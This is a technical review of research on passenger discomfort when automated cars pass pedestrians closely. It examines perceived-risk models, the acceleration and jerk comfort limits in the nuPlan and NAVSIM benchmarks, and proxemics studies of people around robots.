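Here v is the car's speed and t is how many seconds ahead the driver looks. The height of the field, a, is greatest at the car and falls to zero at the distance the car will cover in t seconds, where the field ends. The constant p scales this height. The width, σ, starts at c and grows with distance at rate m. Further terms widen the field when the car is steering. Because z can exceed 1, it is not a true probability.

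The field came from an earlier obstacle-avoidance experiment, *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?* (2020), which found that the field is wider than the car. Drivers therefore respond to some obstacles they would not hit if they drove straight on.

To find realistic values for the model, Kolekar and colleagues used a single volunteer, a 25-year-old man who drove a simulated track ten times at his normal speed and ten times at a higher speed. They then compared the model's driving with published research on seven situations: curves, lane widths, obstacles on the road, parked cars beside it, car following, overtaking and oncoming traffic. The model reproduced the general trends. For example, it moved away from parked cars on one side and slowed down for parked cars on both sides.

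The model acts only when perceived risk exceeds a threshold, much as drivers do in Summala's theory. It first searches for a steering angle that brings the risk back under the threshold, and slows down if there isn't one. This produces some odd behavior. After overtaking, the model doesn't fully return to its lane, because being in the wrong lane adds little perceived risk when nothing is coming. At a junction it would speed up, because there is more open road ahead.

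None of the seven situations involved a pedestrian.

#### Passing a parked van

The 2021 study tested the risk field in a real automated car, a Nissan Leaf. Eight Nissan test drivers each rode 12 laps of a test track, commented aloud on the car's driving, and could take over at any time. Kolekar and colleagues divided each lap into 12 sectors and marked a sector as risky if the driver took over or said that something felt dangerous or uncomfortable.

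The share of risky sectors rose with the risk field's highest value in them. A curve fitted to this relationship had an r² of 0.98 for bends (1 would be a perfect fit) and 0.59 for passing a van parked just outside the lane. Both figures describe averages over groups of sectors, with eight averages from 95 passes for the van, so the field would be less accurate at predicting one driver's reaction to one pass. Results for the two junctions were inconclusive because the field never reached high values there.

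Passing the van resembles passing a pedestrian who is walking alongside the car's path. Drivers objected to some of the passes even though the van was outside the lane. They also complained about getting close to the kerb, so at least some discomfort about closeness doesn't come from intruding on someone's personal space.

The study can't show that the drivers were thinking about risk, because it counted a remark such as "close to the curb" as risky even if the driver said nothing about danger. In the comments marked as risky, words about position, such as "close", "near" and "left", came up 105 times, compared with 45 times for words such as "risky", "scary" and "dangerous". The risk field therefore predicts complaints about closeness fairly well, but those complaints could come from perceived risk or from a dislike of closeness itself.

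### A close pass calculated by hand

The risk field can be applied to the pedestrian walking past the car. The calculation below makes these assumptions:

- The car is 2 m wide and drives straight ahead at 15 km/h (4.17 m/s).
- The pedestrian has just reached the start of the field at the front of the car, so s = 0. The risk is highest there.
- The values are those of the simulator volunteer: p = 0.0064, t = 3.5 seconds and c = 0.5 m.
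- The pedestrian's cost is 2,500, the value fitted for a car, because the model has none for pedestrians.
- Only one grid square counts, at the edge of the pedestrian's body nearest the car.

Since y starts at the car's centre line, a clearance of 0.2 m means y = 1.2 m, and a clearance of 1.2 m means y = 2.2 m. The height of the field is the same in both cases:

a = 0.0064 × (4.17 × 3.5)² = 1.36

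The sideways part differs:

at 0.2 m: exp(−1.2² / 0.5) = 0.056

at 1.2 m: exp(−2.2² / 0.5) = 0.00006

Multiplying by the height and the cost gives a risk of about 191 for the close pass and 0.2 for the wider one. Repeating the calculation at the other two speeds from the Grenoble experiment gives:

| Car's speed | Risk at 0.2 m | Risk at 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Parked | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5 km/h | 48 | 0.05 |
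| 15 km/h | 191 | 0.2 |

The risk field's units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between its values are meaningful. Its value for the close pass, which TTC misses, is about 900 times its value for the wider one. Its value for a parked car is zero, which roughly matches how few viewers objected when the car was parked. However, this result is built into the formula. The field's length is speed multiplied by look-ahead time, so a parked car has no field, and nobody fitted the formula to the reactions of people in parked cars.

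The model also predicts that doubling the speed quadruples the risk, but viewers in Grenoble objected about equally at both speeds. The predicted risk might have been above most viewers' thresholds at both speeds, or the viewers might not have noticed the difference.

A more serious problem is that the comparison between clearances depends almost entirely on c, the width of the risk field at the car. With these assumptions, the risk at 0.2 m divided by the risk at 1.2 m is exp(1.7/c²). The 2021 test-track study used a c of 0.75 m, but He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, refitted the field to two other data sets and got 0.45 m and 1.10 m.

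| Data behind the value | c | Risk at 0.2 m ÷ risk at 1.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway merging | 0.45 m | 4,400 |
| One simulator volunteer | 0.50 m | 900 |
| Test track | 0.75 m | 20 |
| Sudden obstacles | 1.10 m | 4 |

In principle, c is a quarter of the car's width. A value of 0.75 m would mean a car 3 m wide, but a Leaf is about 1.8 m wide, so in practice researchers adjust c to fit their data. Depending on which of these four values is used, the model predicts that an extra metre of clearance removes practically all of the risk or only three quarters of it. Engineers can't use the model to work out how much clearance passengers want until somebody fits it to passengers' reactions to pedestrians.

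The field also extends only in front of the car. Once the pedestrian is level with the passenger's door, he adds nothing to the modeled risk, though the passenger might flinch at that moment. Kolekar and colleagues suggest a field that surrounds the car but haven't worked out its shape.

### The difficulty of avoiding a collision

He, Happee and Wang doubt that people can track the probability of an event as rare as a crash. In their model, perceived risk depends on how hard it would be to avoid a collision, which they call potential collision avoidance difficulty (PCAD) and calculate in four steps.

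1. Adjust both road users' velocities for what the driver fears might happen. The model adds a term for current acceleration and an "imaginary velocity" that points the two road users towards each other. It stands for the possibility that the other one swerves or that the driver's own car drifts.
2. Check for a collision course. The sign of one is that the other road user gets closer while staying in the same direction as seen from the car. To allow for the size of both vehicles, the model compares the directions between their corners.
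3. Find the smallest change in the car's velocity, through braking, steering or both, that would take it off the collision course. This is the avoidance difficulty.
4. Multiply the difficulty by a factor for speed, because faster crashes are worse.

As a formula:

perceived risk = |v_safe − v′| × (v / v_ref)^α

Here v′ is the car's adjusted velocity and v_safe is the nearest velocity that avoids the collision. In the second part, v is the car's actual speed, v_ref is a reference speed such as the speed limit, and α sets how strongly speed matters.

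Without the imaginary velocity, a parallel pass would have zero difficulty at any clearance, so all of its perceived risk must come from the velocity the passenger imagines.

Suppose the pedestrian is 5 m ahead of the front of the car and the two are closing at 20 km/h. They will be level in 0.9 seconds. At a clearance of 0.2 m, a sideways drift of 0.22 m/s would bring them into contact by then. At 1.2 m, it would take a drift of 1.33 m/s, about walking speed. The passenger has to imagine a much smaller drift for the close pass to seem dangerous, so the model can in principle explain why it feels worse.

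#### How well it fits

He and colleagues calibrated the model on two sets of ratings. The first had 414 ratings from a simulator in which another car merged onto the motorway in front of the automated car and braked. The second had 2,496 ratings from the earlier experiment in which an obstacle suddenly appeared in one of 77 positions ahead of a car travelling at 90 km/h. They compared their model with the risk field, a regression based on the gap to the vehicle ahead and how hard it brakes, and a model based on the energy of a possible crash.

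The table gives each model's typical error on a ten-point scale, first with settings fitted to the same data and then with settings taken from the other data set.

| Model | Merging, own settings | Merging, other settings | Obstacles, own settings | Obstacles, other settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance difficulty | 2.25 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.28 |
| Risk field | 2.58 | 5.14 | 2.17 | 3.19 |
| Regression | 2.18 | 7.72 | 3.20 | 3.20 |
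| Crash energy | 2.76 | 4.86 | 3.34 | 3.48 |

The avoidance-difficulty model was never the most accurate with its own settings, but it carried over from one situation to another far better than the other models. This is good evidence that it captures something general about risk on the road. He et al. also report an R² of 0.90 on both data sets, but only for ratings averaged over many people. For individual ratings, an error of more than two points out of ten is large.

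The obstacle data may also favour this model. According to He and colleagues, participants in that experiment rated how much steering effort the obstacle required. If so, it isn't surprising that a model of how hard an obstacle is to avoid predicts their ratings.

The data provide little evidence about the effect of speed. In the merging data, any α from 0 to 2.5 gave an R² between 0.80 and 0.90, and an α of 0 means that speed doesn't affect the last factor. The researchers set α to 0 for the obstacle data. With any α above 0, the model gives a parked car zero risk, but as with the risk field, the data include no test of this assumption.

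The fitted settings also can't be used for pedestrians. In the merging data, the other vehicle's imaginary sideways velocity has a spread of 3.86 m/s, which is a running pace. That may suit a car changing lanes on a motorway, but it would be too large for someone walking past a parked car.

### How perceived risk rises and falls

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, collected far more data. They showed 2,164 people simulated videos of an automated car on a motorway. The videos covered 105 scripted events of four kinds: the car ahead braked hard, another car merged in front and braked, a car in the next lane moved across, or the automated car itself merged into dense traffic. Each participant watched 16 events in six-second clips and rated the most dangerous moment of each clip from 0 to 10. After the researchers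 removed unreliable responses, 141,628 ratings remained.

A single rating for six seconds doesn't show whether the risk was brief or lasted the whole time. To estimate how it changed, the researchers modelled each event as a baseline plus a series of bumps that rise quickly and fall slowly. They placed the bumps at the scripted times of actions such as lane changes or braking, then fitted the baseline and bump heights so that the peak in each clip was close to the participant's rating. The shape of the bumps came from a separate simulator study, in which people reported their perceived risk continuously with a handset.

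The researchers also used that simulator study, which had 25 participants, as a check. They set aside nine of its events, reduced each continuous recording to its maximums over three six-second intervals, and tried to reconstruct the recording from those three values. The reconstructions were off by 0.29 points on average, and their rank correlation with the original recordings averaged 0.72.

This is a good result, but the check was easier than the real task. The researchers also gave the method the first and last values of each recording, which they didn't have for the online ratings. All nine events involved a car merging and braking. In their 2023 paper, He, Happee and Wang rejected continuous ratings from a similar simulator experiment because participants pressed the button in a fixed pattern regardless of the actual risk. If the handset ratings have the same problem, the inferred curves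 will too.

The inferred curves show differences that peak ratings miss. In one clip, the automated car followed another closely throughout, and the average and peak perceived risk were both 5.41. In another, the car ahead braked suddenly, and perceived risk peaked at 5.11 but averaged only 2.78. Similarly, a slow drive past a long line of pedestrians could bother a passenger much more than a single pass at the same clearance, even if the worst moment felt the same.

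He and his colleagues then trained a neural network to predict the curves from 36 measurements of the vehicles' motion. On events left out of its training data, its average error was 0.51 points, compared with 1.62 for the avoidance-difficulty model and 2.12 for the risk field. So the two formulas leave out much of what affects perceived risk, even on motorways, where they should do best.

#### Different cues at different times

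The network relied on two kinds of measurements: conflict cues, such as relative speed and how hard the car would need to brake, and stability cues, such as speed and the distance to other vehicles. At a medium level of risk, conflict cues made up 58% of the network's reliance when risk was rising and 43% when it was steady. Stability cues mattered more when risk was falling than when it was rising.

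If people work the same way, a passenger would pay most attention to closing speed and braking while a situation is getting worse, and relatively more to distance once it stops getting worse. A single fixed formula for perceived risk would then be wrong for part of every encounter.

But the method may have produced some of this pattern. The inferred curves rise at lane changes and braking because the researchers put the bumps there, and relative speed and braking demand also change most at those moments. The network could therefore learn to associate these conflict cues with rising risk even if participants' feelings changed somewhat differently. The analysis also describes the cues the network used, and people may have relied on others.

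For a car passing a pedestrian, all of this is indirect. The videos showed motorway traffic, and participants rated danger, not discomfort.

### Does discomfort reduce to perceived risk?

Models of perceived risk offer a reasonable explanation of why close passes make passengers uncomfortable. They explain how a pass can feel dangerous without a collision course, and why it should matter whether the car is moving. They measure risk from the car rather than from the passenger's body, which fits the Grenoble results. They also explain why people dislike passing close to vans and kerbs, which a theory based on personal space does not.

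Perceived risk also covers discomfort that closeness can't explain, such as the unease passengers reported at red traffic lights. The risk field can't currently predict this unease because it responds only to physical objects, but Kolekar and colleagues propose adding a cost for traffic lights. The ease of adding costs is also a weakness, because if researchers can add one whenever people are uncomfortable, no result could count against the theory.

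A few Grenoble viewers objected to a close pass even when the car was parked. This is hard to reconcile with the models, which put perceived risk at zero in that case, but the evidence for these objections is thin.

#### Discomfort on someone else's behalf

A larger problem is whose risk the models measure. In the crash-energy model, the consequence of a collision is:

½ × M × β² × (relative speed)²

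where M is the mass of the passenger's car and β is the other road user's share of the combined mass. This is the energy of the speed change that the passenger's own car would undergo. For two cars of 1,500 kg each, β² is 0.25. For a 1,500 kg car and a 75 kg pedestrian, it is about 0.0023. At the same relative speed and probability of collision, the pedestrian counts for about 110 times less than the other car.

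That makes sense as a measure of danger to the passenger, who would probably be unhurt if the car hit someone at 15 km/h. But passengers clearly mind passing close to pedestrians. If their discomfort is about risk, it must largely be about risk to the pedestrian.

An engineer can allow for this in the risk field by giving pedestrians a very high cost. The formula would still work, but the cost would now represent how much the passenger cares about other people. None of these studies measured that concern, and it can't be inferred from the motorway data, because a crash between two cars endangers the people in both.

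A high penalty for hitting pedestrians would also leave out discomfort that doesn't involve an injury. Suppose a car passes within 0.3 m of a man, who presses himself against a wall and glares at the passenger. The passenger may feel embarrassed at having frightened him, even if the car was never going to touch him. A risk model gives this pass the same score as one in which the man doesn't notice the car.

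Experimenters could test whether collision risk alone explains passengers' discomfort by filming a car passing a pedestrian in the same way twice, once with the pedestrian relaxed and once with the pedestrian startled. If passengers objected more to the second film, collision risk would probably not be the whole explanation. The experimenters would also need to ask passengers how likely the pedestrian seemed to stumble, since a startled person may look less predictable.

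Some modellers already treat risk and discomfort as different things. *A risk-based driver behaviour model* assumes that drivers try to limit risk, discomfort and inefficient travel at the same time. But discomfort in that model may well mean harsh acceleration rather than closeness, so this is weak support for a separate proximity term.

#### What a better risk model would replace

Perceived risk probably explains most of the discomfort when a moving car passes someone at 0.2 m, as long as it includes the risk to the pedestrian. But a policy trained to avoid collisions wouldn't necessarily avoid discomfort, because perceived risk can differ a lot from actual risk. A car with excellent sensors and steering might be able to pass a pedestrian at 0.4 m with almost no chance of hitting him, while a passenger who can't judge the car's abilities finds the pass alarming.

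A more accurate estimate of actual risk would make the driving policy pass even closer, because it would learn that it can safely leave less room. Only a model of the risk passengers perceive would discourage these close passes. An engineer would have to fit that model to passengers' reactions and add it to the objective alongside actual collision risk, which is much the same work as adding a term for discomfort.

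## Limits on acceleration and jerk as a stand-in for comfort

The comfort term in the nuPlan and NAVSIM scores describes only how the car itself moves, so it does not cover proximity discomfort, which would need a separate term. A ride counts as comfortable if its acceleration and jerk stay within fixed limits, which together form a comfort envelope. Researchers who train driving policies mostly use "comfort" in the same way. These limits are also an imperfect measure of motion discomfort.

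### Five limits, or seven

Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort by Construction*, use a comfort envelope that Bae and colleagues published in 2019. It limits five things:

- acceleration when speeding up
- deceleration when braking
- sideways acceleration
- jerk along the direction of travel
- sideways jerk

Bae and colleagues set limits on acceleration and jerk at several levels. The tightest come from public transport, where standing passengers can lose their balance. The "normal" limits are based on what seated occupants tolerate, and the "aggressive" ones on the extremes of observed human driving.

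nuPlan has seven limits. Motional's *nuplan-devkit*, the software that computes the scores, uses these defaults:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² |
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Sideways acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Jerk along the direction of travel | 4.13 m/s³ |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ |
| Yaw rate (how fast the car rotates) | 0.95 rad/s |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² |

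Motional, the company behind nuPlan, chose these values by examining recordings of expert human drivers. A drive scores 1 for comfort if it stays within all seven limits and 0 if it breaks any of them, so a drive with one jolt slightly over a limit gets the same score as a drive full of violent ones.

NAVSIM uses the same limits. The human drivers in its recordings scored 99.9 out of 100 on them, according to *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024). The limits therefore exclude only driving rougher than almost anything those drivers did, and passengers may want a much gentler ride.

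de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, measured what people tolerate. They sat 23 people in a moving simulator in Delft with their eyes closed and gave each of them 136 short pushes forwards, backwards, left or right. Participants rated the discomfort of each push with a number, using an average push as 100. Afterwards they matched their numbers to seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible", which let the researchers compare one person's ratings with another's.

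| Direction | nuPlan limit | "So-so" up to | "Terrible" above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards (speeding up) | 2.40 m/s² | 1.23 m/s² | 2.12 m/s² |
| Backwards (braking) | 4.05 m/s² | 1.13 m/s² | 2.02 m/s² |
| Sideways | 4.89 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² | 1.87 m/s² |

nuPlan's sideways limit is more than twice the level that these participants would have called terrible. On a bend with a radius of 20 m, a car reaches nuPlan's limit at about 36 km/h and the end of the "so-so" range at about 16 km/h.

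This comparison is a little unfair to nuPlan. A passenger who can see a bend coming will probably tolerate more than someone with closed eyes, and participants said that not knowing when a push would come was uncomfortable in itself. The strongest push was only 2 m/s², so the longitudinal thresholds for "terrible" are slight extrapolations. But ordinary driving rarely comes near nuPlan's limits. When de Winkel and colleagues recorded urban driving in The Hague, 99% of accelerations were below 2.2 m/s². A policy could pass nuPlan's comfort test on every drive and still give a ride that many people would find rough.

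### Does jerk make people uncomfortable?

The evidence for limiting jerk is weaker than the evidence for limiting acceleration. de Winkel and colleagues expected discomfort to rise with both. Discomfort rose with acceleration for 22 of the 23 participants. With higher jerk, it fell for 12 participants, rose for six, and showed no detectable change for five. In a model of all the ratings, an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration added about 2.3 points of discomfort on a seven-point scale, while an extra 10 m/s³ of jerk subtracted half a point.

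The likely reason is that jerkier pushes were shorter. Many of the pushes followed one full cycle of a sine wave, for which

duration = 2π × peak acceleration / peak jerk

A push with a peak acceleration of 1.1 m/s² lasts 0.86 seconds and moves the seat 13 cm if its peak jerk is 8 m/s³. If the peak jerk is 15 m/s³, the push lasts 0.46 seconds and moves the seat less than 4 cm. Some participants said the briefest pushes ended too soon to matter, while others disliked the stronger kick.

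A jerk limit may still be useful, because the experiment tested jerk only up to 15 m/s³ and left out the sudden jumps in acceleration that occur in abrupt braking. But nuPlan's limit of 8.37 m/s³ on total jerk is well inside the tested range, where more jerk did not, on average, make people less comfortable.

### Policies trained without limits

A learned policy can produce jerks far beyond that range if nothing in its training discourages them. Rothenhäusler and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies in PufferDrive, a simulator that builds flat, top-down traffic scenes from Waymo's recordings. The policy drives all the vehicles in a scene at once, for up to 9.1 seconds. They trained the policies on 80,000 scenes and tested them on another 10,000. The training used a simple reward that covered reaching a goal, colliding and leaving the road.

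Every 0.1 seconds, the policy picks one of 91 combinations of seven accelerations and 13 steering commands. The simulator's standard version doesn't limit how much the action can change between steps, so a car can brake fully in one step and accelerate fully in the next. If a car switched from nuPlan's limit for braking to its limit for speeding up, its acceleration would change by 6.45 m/s² in 0.1 seconds, a jerk of 64.5 m/s³. That is more than 15 times nuPlan's jerk limit, even though neither acceleration breaks a limit by itself.

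The policies trained this way reached 98.7% of their goals and collided in 0.48% of cases. They also exceeded the "aggressive" limits on far more than a quarter of their steps, mostly through sideways jerk. The worst jerk was about 46 times the limit. The violations typically came just before sharp turns and narrow gaps, where the car avoided a crash by braking and steering hard at the last moment.

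#### Rebuilding the action grid

Simply cutting off any command that exceeds a limit causes a different problem. For a car with wheelbase L, speed v and front wheels turned by an angle δ:

sideways acceleration = v² × tan δ / L

The permitted steering angle therefore shrinks quickly as the car speeds up. With a wheelbase of 2.8 m and a limit of 3 m/s², invented for this example, the wheels can turn by about 19° at 18 km/h but only 1.2° at 72 km/h. At the higher speed, most of a fixed set of steering commands would exceed the limit. Reducing them to the limit would make many of the policy's 91 actions identical, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues call grid collapse.

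Their adaptive model avoids this by rebuilding the grid at every step:

1. It works out which accelerations the car may have next. With a jerk limit of 4 m/s³, acceleration can change by at most 0.4 m/s² in a tenth of a second, so a car braking at 1 m/s² can brake at anything from 0.6 to 1.4 m/s² in the next step. The overall limits on acceleration also apply.
2. It converts the permitted sideways accelerations into a range of steering rates, meaning how fast the front wheels may turn left or right.
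3. It tries 17 steering rates within that range and calculates which forward accelerations are safe to combine with each one. This is necessary because sideways acceleration depends on both steering and speed.
4. It finds a large rectangle of steering rates and accelerations in which every combination respects the limits.
5. It spreads the 91 actions over this rectangle. The outermost actions lie on its edges, and the middle one repeats what the car has just done, if the limits still permit that.

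The same action number now means different things at different moments, so the policy also receives the rectangle's edges and the previous action as inputs. With the grid rebuilt this way, the car almost never breaks a limit. The rare exceptions include cases where the front wheels can't turn far enough.

#### What the limits cost

| Action grid | Goals reached | Collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
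| No limits | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Adaptive, "aggressive" limits | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Adaptive, "normal" limits | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

Collisions more than tripled under the looser limits and rose nearly fivefold under the tighter ones. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the effect as small because goal completion fell by less than two points under the "aggressive" limits. But the increase in collisions is large, and it matters more for safety.

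Rebuilding the grid made less difference than the problem of grid collapse would suggest. A version that just cut commands back to the permitted rectangle reached 96.77% of goals under the "aggressive" limits, 0.12 percentage points below the adaptive model. Under the "normal" limits, its collision rate was slightly lower than the adaptive model's, at 2.12% against 2.27%. The adaptive model may be better in particular situations, such as the slalom the researchers built as a stress test, but any advantage is barely visible in averages over thousands of scenes.

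Staying inside the limits also didn't make the policy gentle. Under the "aggressive" limits, the adaptive model spent about 74% of its driving time at forward accelerations or braking rates beyond the "normal" limits. Its reward had no term for smoothness, so training didn't discourage driving close to the limits. A passenger would have felt the extremes of human driving for most of the trip, even though the car committed hardly any comfort violations.

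#### Do the unconstrained scores flatter the policy?

Rothenhäusler and colleagues argue that without limits on acceleration and jerk, safety scores reflect what the simulator permits more than how well the policy drives. They have a good point, because some of the avoided crashes depended on changes in acceleration that no real car could reproduce, and a collision rate of 0.48% does not show this. Anyone who compared two policies by collisions alone could choose the one that better exploited the simulator.

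But the rise from 0.48% to 1.65% doesn't measure how much the original score was inflated, because comfort limits are much tighter than physical limits. A real car can brake harder than a comfort envelope permits, and a passenger would rather be jolted than hit someone. So a real car might also have avoided some of the crashes that the unrestricted policy avoided, by exceeding the comfort limits. Rothenhäusler and colleagues acknowledge that tighter limits restrict defensive reactions, and suggest looser limits for anyone who wants a wider safety margin. Repeating the experiment with limits set by tyres and brakes, and counting uncomfortable moments separately, would be more informative.

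Part of the rise in collisions under the comfort limits may come from harder training rather than the loss of emergency manoeuvres. In another version of the simulator, the policy chooses jerk directly. Its acceleration is capped, but it can still break the jerk limits, and it collided in 1.16% of cases, more than twice as often as the standard version. Rothenhäusler and colleagues attribute this largely to harder learning, because a single action barely changes the car's path.

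All these policies drove poorly by real-world standards. A collision rate of 1.65% is about one crash for every 60 vehicles in scenes lasting nine seconds. A more capable policy would detect hazards earlier and need fewer sudden manoeuvres, so driving smoothly might reduce its safety much less. No passengers took part, so the claim that nobody would accept the unrestricted driving is based on the acceleration and jerk limits rather than on passengers' reactions, though it is plausible for jerks at 46 times the limit.

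### A learned controller with people on board

In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (2022), Peng, Merat and colleagues had people rate a learned controller in a motion simulator at the University of Leeds and compared it with recordings of two human drivers. The researchers had picked one recording as typical of defensive drivers and the other as typical of aggressive ones. The learned controller was a neural network trained to imitate ten other people who had driven the same simulated road.

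Twenty-four people rode in a car body inside a dome that moved with the simulated car. The route copied a real road in Bedfordshire, with villages, sharp bends and stretches at 60 mph. They took every ride twice, once to rate comfort and once to rate how natural the driving felt. On the comfort rides, a beep prompted them to rate each of 24 sections from −5 (extremely uncomfortable) to +5 (extremely comfortable).

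Participants rated the defensive human driver the most comfortable by far and the learned controller the least comfortable. The odds of a high comfort rating were 7.2 times as high for the defensive driver as for the learned controller, and 1.8 times as high for the aggressive driver. The second difference is less certain, because the ratings for the aggressive driver and the learned controller did not differ significantly when participants gave one overall rating at the end of each ride.

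A controller trained to copy people was less comfortable than recorded human driving, at least when compared section by section. This is a warning that imitation learning can produce an unpleasant ride even when the average error is small, but it is weak evidence about learned policies in general. The controller was trained on only ten people's driving and looked just one second ahead, which probably made its speed fluctuate. Some of the accelerations it commanded were too strong for the simulator to reproduce. It also kept close to the middle of its lane, whereas the human drivers cut corners.

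#### Which measurements predicted comfort

In *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (2025), Peng, Wei and colleagues returned to the same ratings to find which features of the driving had affected them. For each road section, they took the highest value of eight quantities, including speed, acceleration, jerk and position on the road, and estimated how the comfort rating changed with each one, with the others held constant. The figures below are for a rise of one standard deviation in each quantity.

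| Quantity | Change in comfort rating |
|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration | −0.93 |
| Yaw acceleration | −0.57 |
| Yaw rate | +0.37 |
| Jerk along the direction of travel | +0.34 |
| Yaw (angle of rotation) | +0.19 |
| Speed | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Acceleration along the direction of travel | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Distance from the centre of the road | −0.07 (not significant) |

Sideways acceleration mattered most, and the figure for jerk was positive. Both results agree with the Delft experiment. Peng and colleagues also explain the positive figure by suggesting that high jerks are usually brief. The route had no sudden braking, so the result doesn't show that passengers would find it comfortable. The researchers left out sideways jerk because it rose and fell almost exactly with yaw acceleration. Yaw acceleration made people less comfortable, so sideways jerk may too.

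Together, the eight quantities accounted for only 11% of the variation in comfort ratings. Adding the identities of the rater and the controller raised this to 47%. A fixed envelope can't allow for the large differences between passengers. The controllers also evidently differed in ways not reflected in these peak values, perhaps in how often they changed speed or how early they slowed for a bend.

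The result for distance from the centre of the road is not evidence that closeness doesn't matter, because there were no pedestrians and no other traffic. Parked cars, hedges and fences stood beside parts of the road, but all three controllers kept to similar positions, so participants had little difference to react to. Distance from the centre also doesn't measure clearance, since a car one metre from the centre line could be right next to a hedge or beside an open field. Peng and colleagues suggest that the scenes may not have been critical enough to raise concerns about distance, and call for studies with other road users.

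This was the only learned controller in any of the passenger experiments described so far, and it never had to pass a pedestrian.

### A perfect score at 0.2 metres

Suppose a car drives past a pedestrian in a straight line at a constant speed v. If x is its position along the road after t seconds, and y is its sideways position measured from the pedestrian, then

x = v × t

y = d

where d is a constant that depends on the clearance. Velocity is the rate at which these positions change, which is v along the road and zero sideways. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, so it is zero in both directions, and so is jerk. The car doesn't rotate, which makes its yaw rate and yaw acceleration zero too. The clearance drops out at the first step because it never changes.

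All seven of nuPlan's quantities are therefore zero, and the pass gets the full comfort score whether the clearance is 0.2 m or 1.2 m. Tighter limits would make no difference, because zero is within any limit. Collision counts, TTC and PET don't flag the pass either, so a policy can repeat it without losing points for safety or comfort.

In NAVSIM, Dauner and colleagues tested an extreme example of smooth but terrible driving, a program that always continues straight at its current speed, whatever is in front of it. On a set of difficult scenes, it scored 68.6 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 22.4 overall. Its comfort score was 100, slightly higher than the human drivers' 99.9.

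A real car driving straight makes small steering corrections and rolls over bumps, so its acceleration is never exactly zero. This doesn't affect the argument, because those movements are the same whether or not a pedestrian is nearby. The people in the Grenoble study felt no motion, so acceleration and jerk can't explain why they objected to close passes. These measures also can't explain the extra discomfort a pedestrian caused in the Leuven simulator.

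#### When giving room costs points

Limits on motion might still help indirectly. A car that obeys nuPlan's jerk limits needs at least about a second and a half to move one metre sideways, so it can't leave a pedestrian extra room at the last moment. A policy trained under such limits has to steer early if it steers at all, and early steering reduced perceived risk in the Nantes simulator. But the limits give it no reason to steer if it can pass safely without doing so. Rothenhäusler and colleagues report collisions but not clearances, so their results don't show whether the restricted policies left people more room.

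Moving over also causes some motion discomfort. A smooth shift of one metre in three seconds has a peak sideways acceleration of about 0.7 m/s², which the Delft participants would have called "so-so". Taking four seconds lowers the peak to about 0.4 m/s², which they would have called "good". These figures are rough because the Delft simulator couldn't move far enough to reproduce such a slow shift. Still, a passenger who dislikes close passes would probably accept that much sway in exchange for an extra metre of clearance.

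NAVSIM v2 can penalise this gentle manoeuvre. Cao and colleagues describe its two comfort terms in their supplementary material. History comfort joins the policy's plan to the 1.5 seconds of human driving before it and applies nuPlan's limits to the combined trajectory. Extended comfort compares the plan with the policy's previous one. The root-mean-square difference between the two plans must stay below 0.7 m/s² for acceleration, 0.5 m/s³ for jerk, 0.1 rad/s for yaw rate and 0.1 rad/s² for yaw acceleration. *CodeWAM* still used these limits in November 2026.

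Extended comfort sensibly penalises a policy that keeps changing its plan, because the changes will jolt passengers. But it can also penalise a policy for giving a pedestrian more room. Suppose a policy first plans to drive straight past a pedestrian, then half a second later plans to move over by a metre during the next three seconds. The jerk in the two plans differs by about 1 m/s³, twice the limit, so the new plan fails. It also loses the lane-keeping points. If everything else is perfect, the policy's score falls from 1 to 0.75, while a policy that still passes close to the pedestrian scores 1. The comfort penalty disappears if the policy plans the move as soon as the pedestrian comes into view, but the lane-keeping penalty can remain.

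*GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for driving models that combine vision and language, reports that reinforcement learning lowered one model's NAVSIM v2 score by 5.1 points on the standard test scenes, mostly because of lower scores for extended comfort and lane keeping. The model may have become less steady, which would be bad for passengers. It could also have lost some of the points by moving aside for other road users. The scores alone can't show how much each contributed, so researchers would have to measure how much room the model left other road users before and after the training.

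## How personal space around vehicles differs from personal space around robots

Unlike benchmarks for mobile robots, benchmarks for learned driving policies do not score the gap a car leaves beside a pedestrian. Roboticists have worked for more than twenty years on how robots should move around people, and an engineer could copy one of their measures to score a car's clearance. That makes sense only if people react to cars much as they react to robots.

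In *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation*, Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues (2023) distinguish autonomous vehicles from mobile robots by whether they carry passengers. They expect some norms to apply to every type of machine and others to only one. Most of the papers they reviewed concern mobile robots, so claims specific to vehicles rest on much less research.

### How close people stand to robots

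Programmers sometimes put Hall's zones into the map a robot uses to plan its path, but people often stand closer to robots than those zones suggest. In *Come Closer* (2023), people approached a stationary robot receptionist. Those who communicated with it in words stood 0.41 to 1.47 m away, and those who communicated without words stood 0.23 to 2.08 m away. Hall's zone for business between strangers is 1.2 to 3.6 m. The ranges in the experiment run from the closest participant to the furthest, so one unusually bold person could have set the lower end.

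Personal space also varies from one robot to another. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Extending Quantitative Proxemics and Trust to HRI* (human–robot interaction), put the personal zone around a humanoid 1.35 m tall at only 0.4 to 0.6 m. Torta and co-workers found that older people stopped a small humanoid farther away, at 1.6 to 1.8 m. A meta-analysis can average such results, but the average would not describe any particular robot. The underlying data are also rough. In the notes to the data for their meta-analysis *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) explain that they had to get some values by email and estimate others from figures and text.

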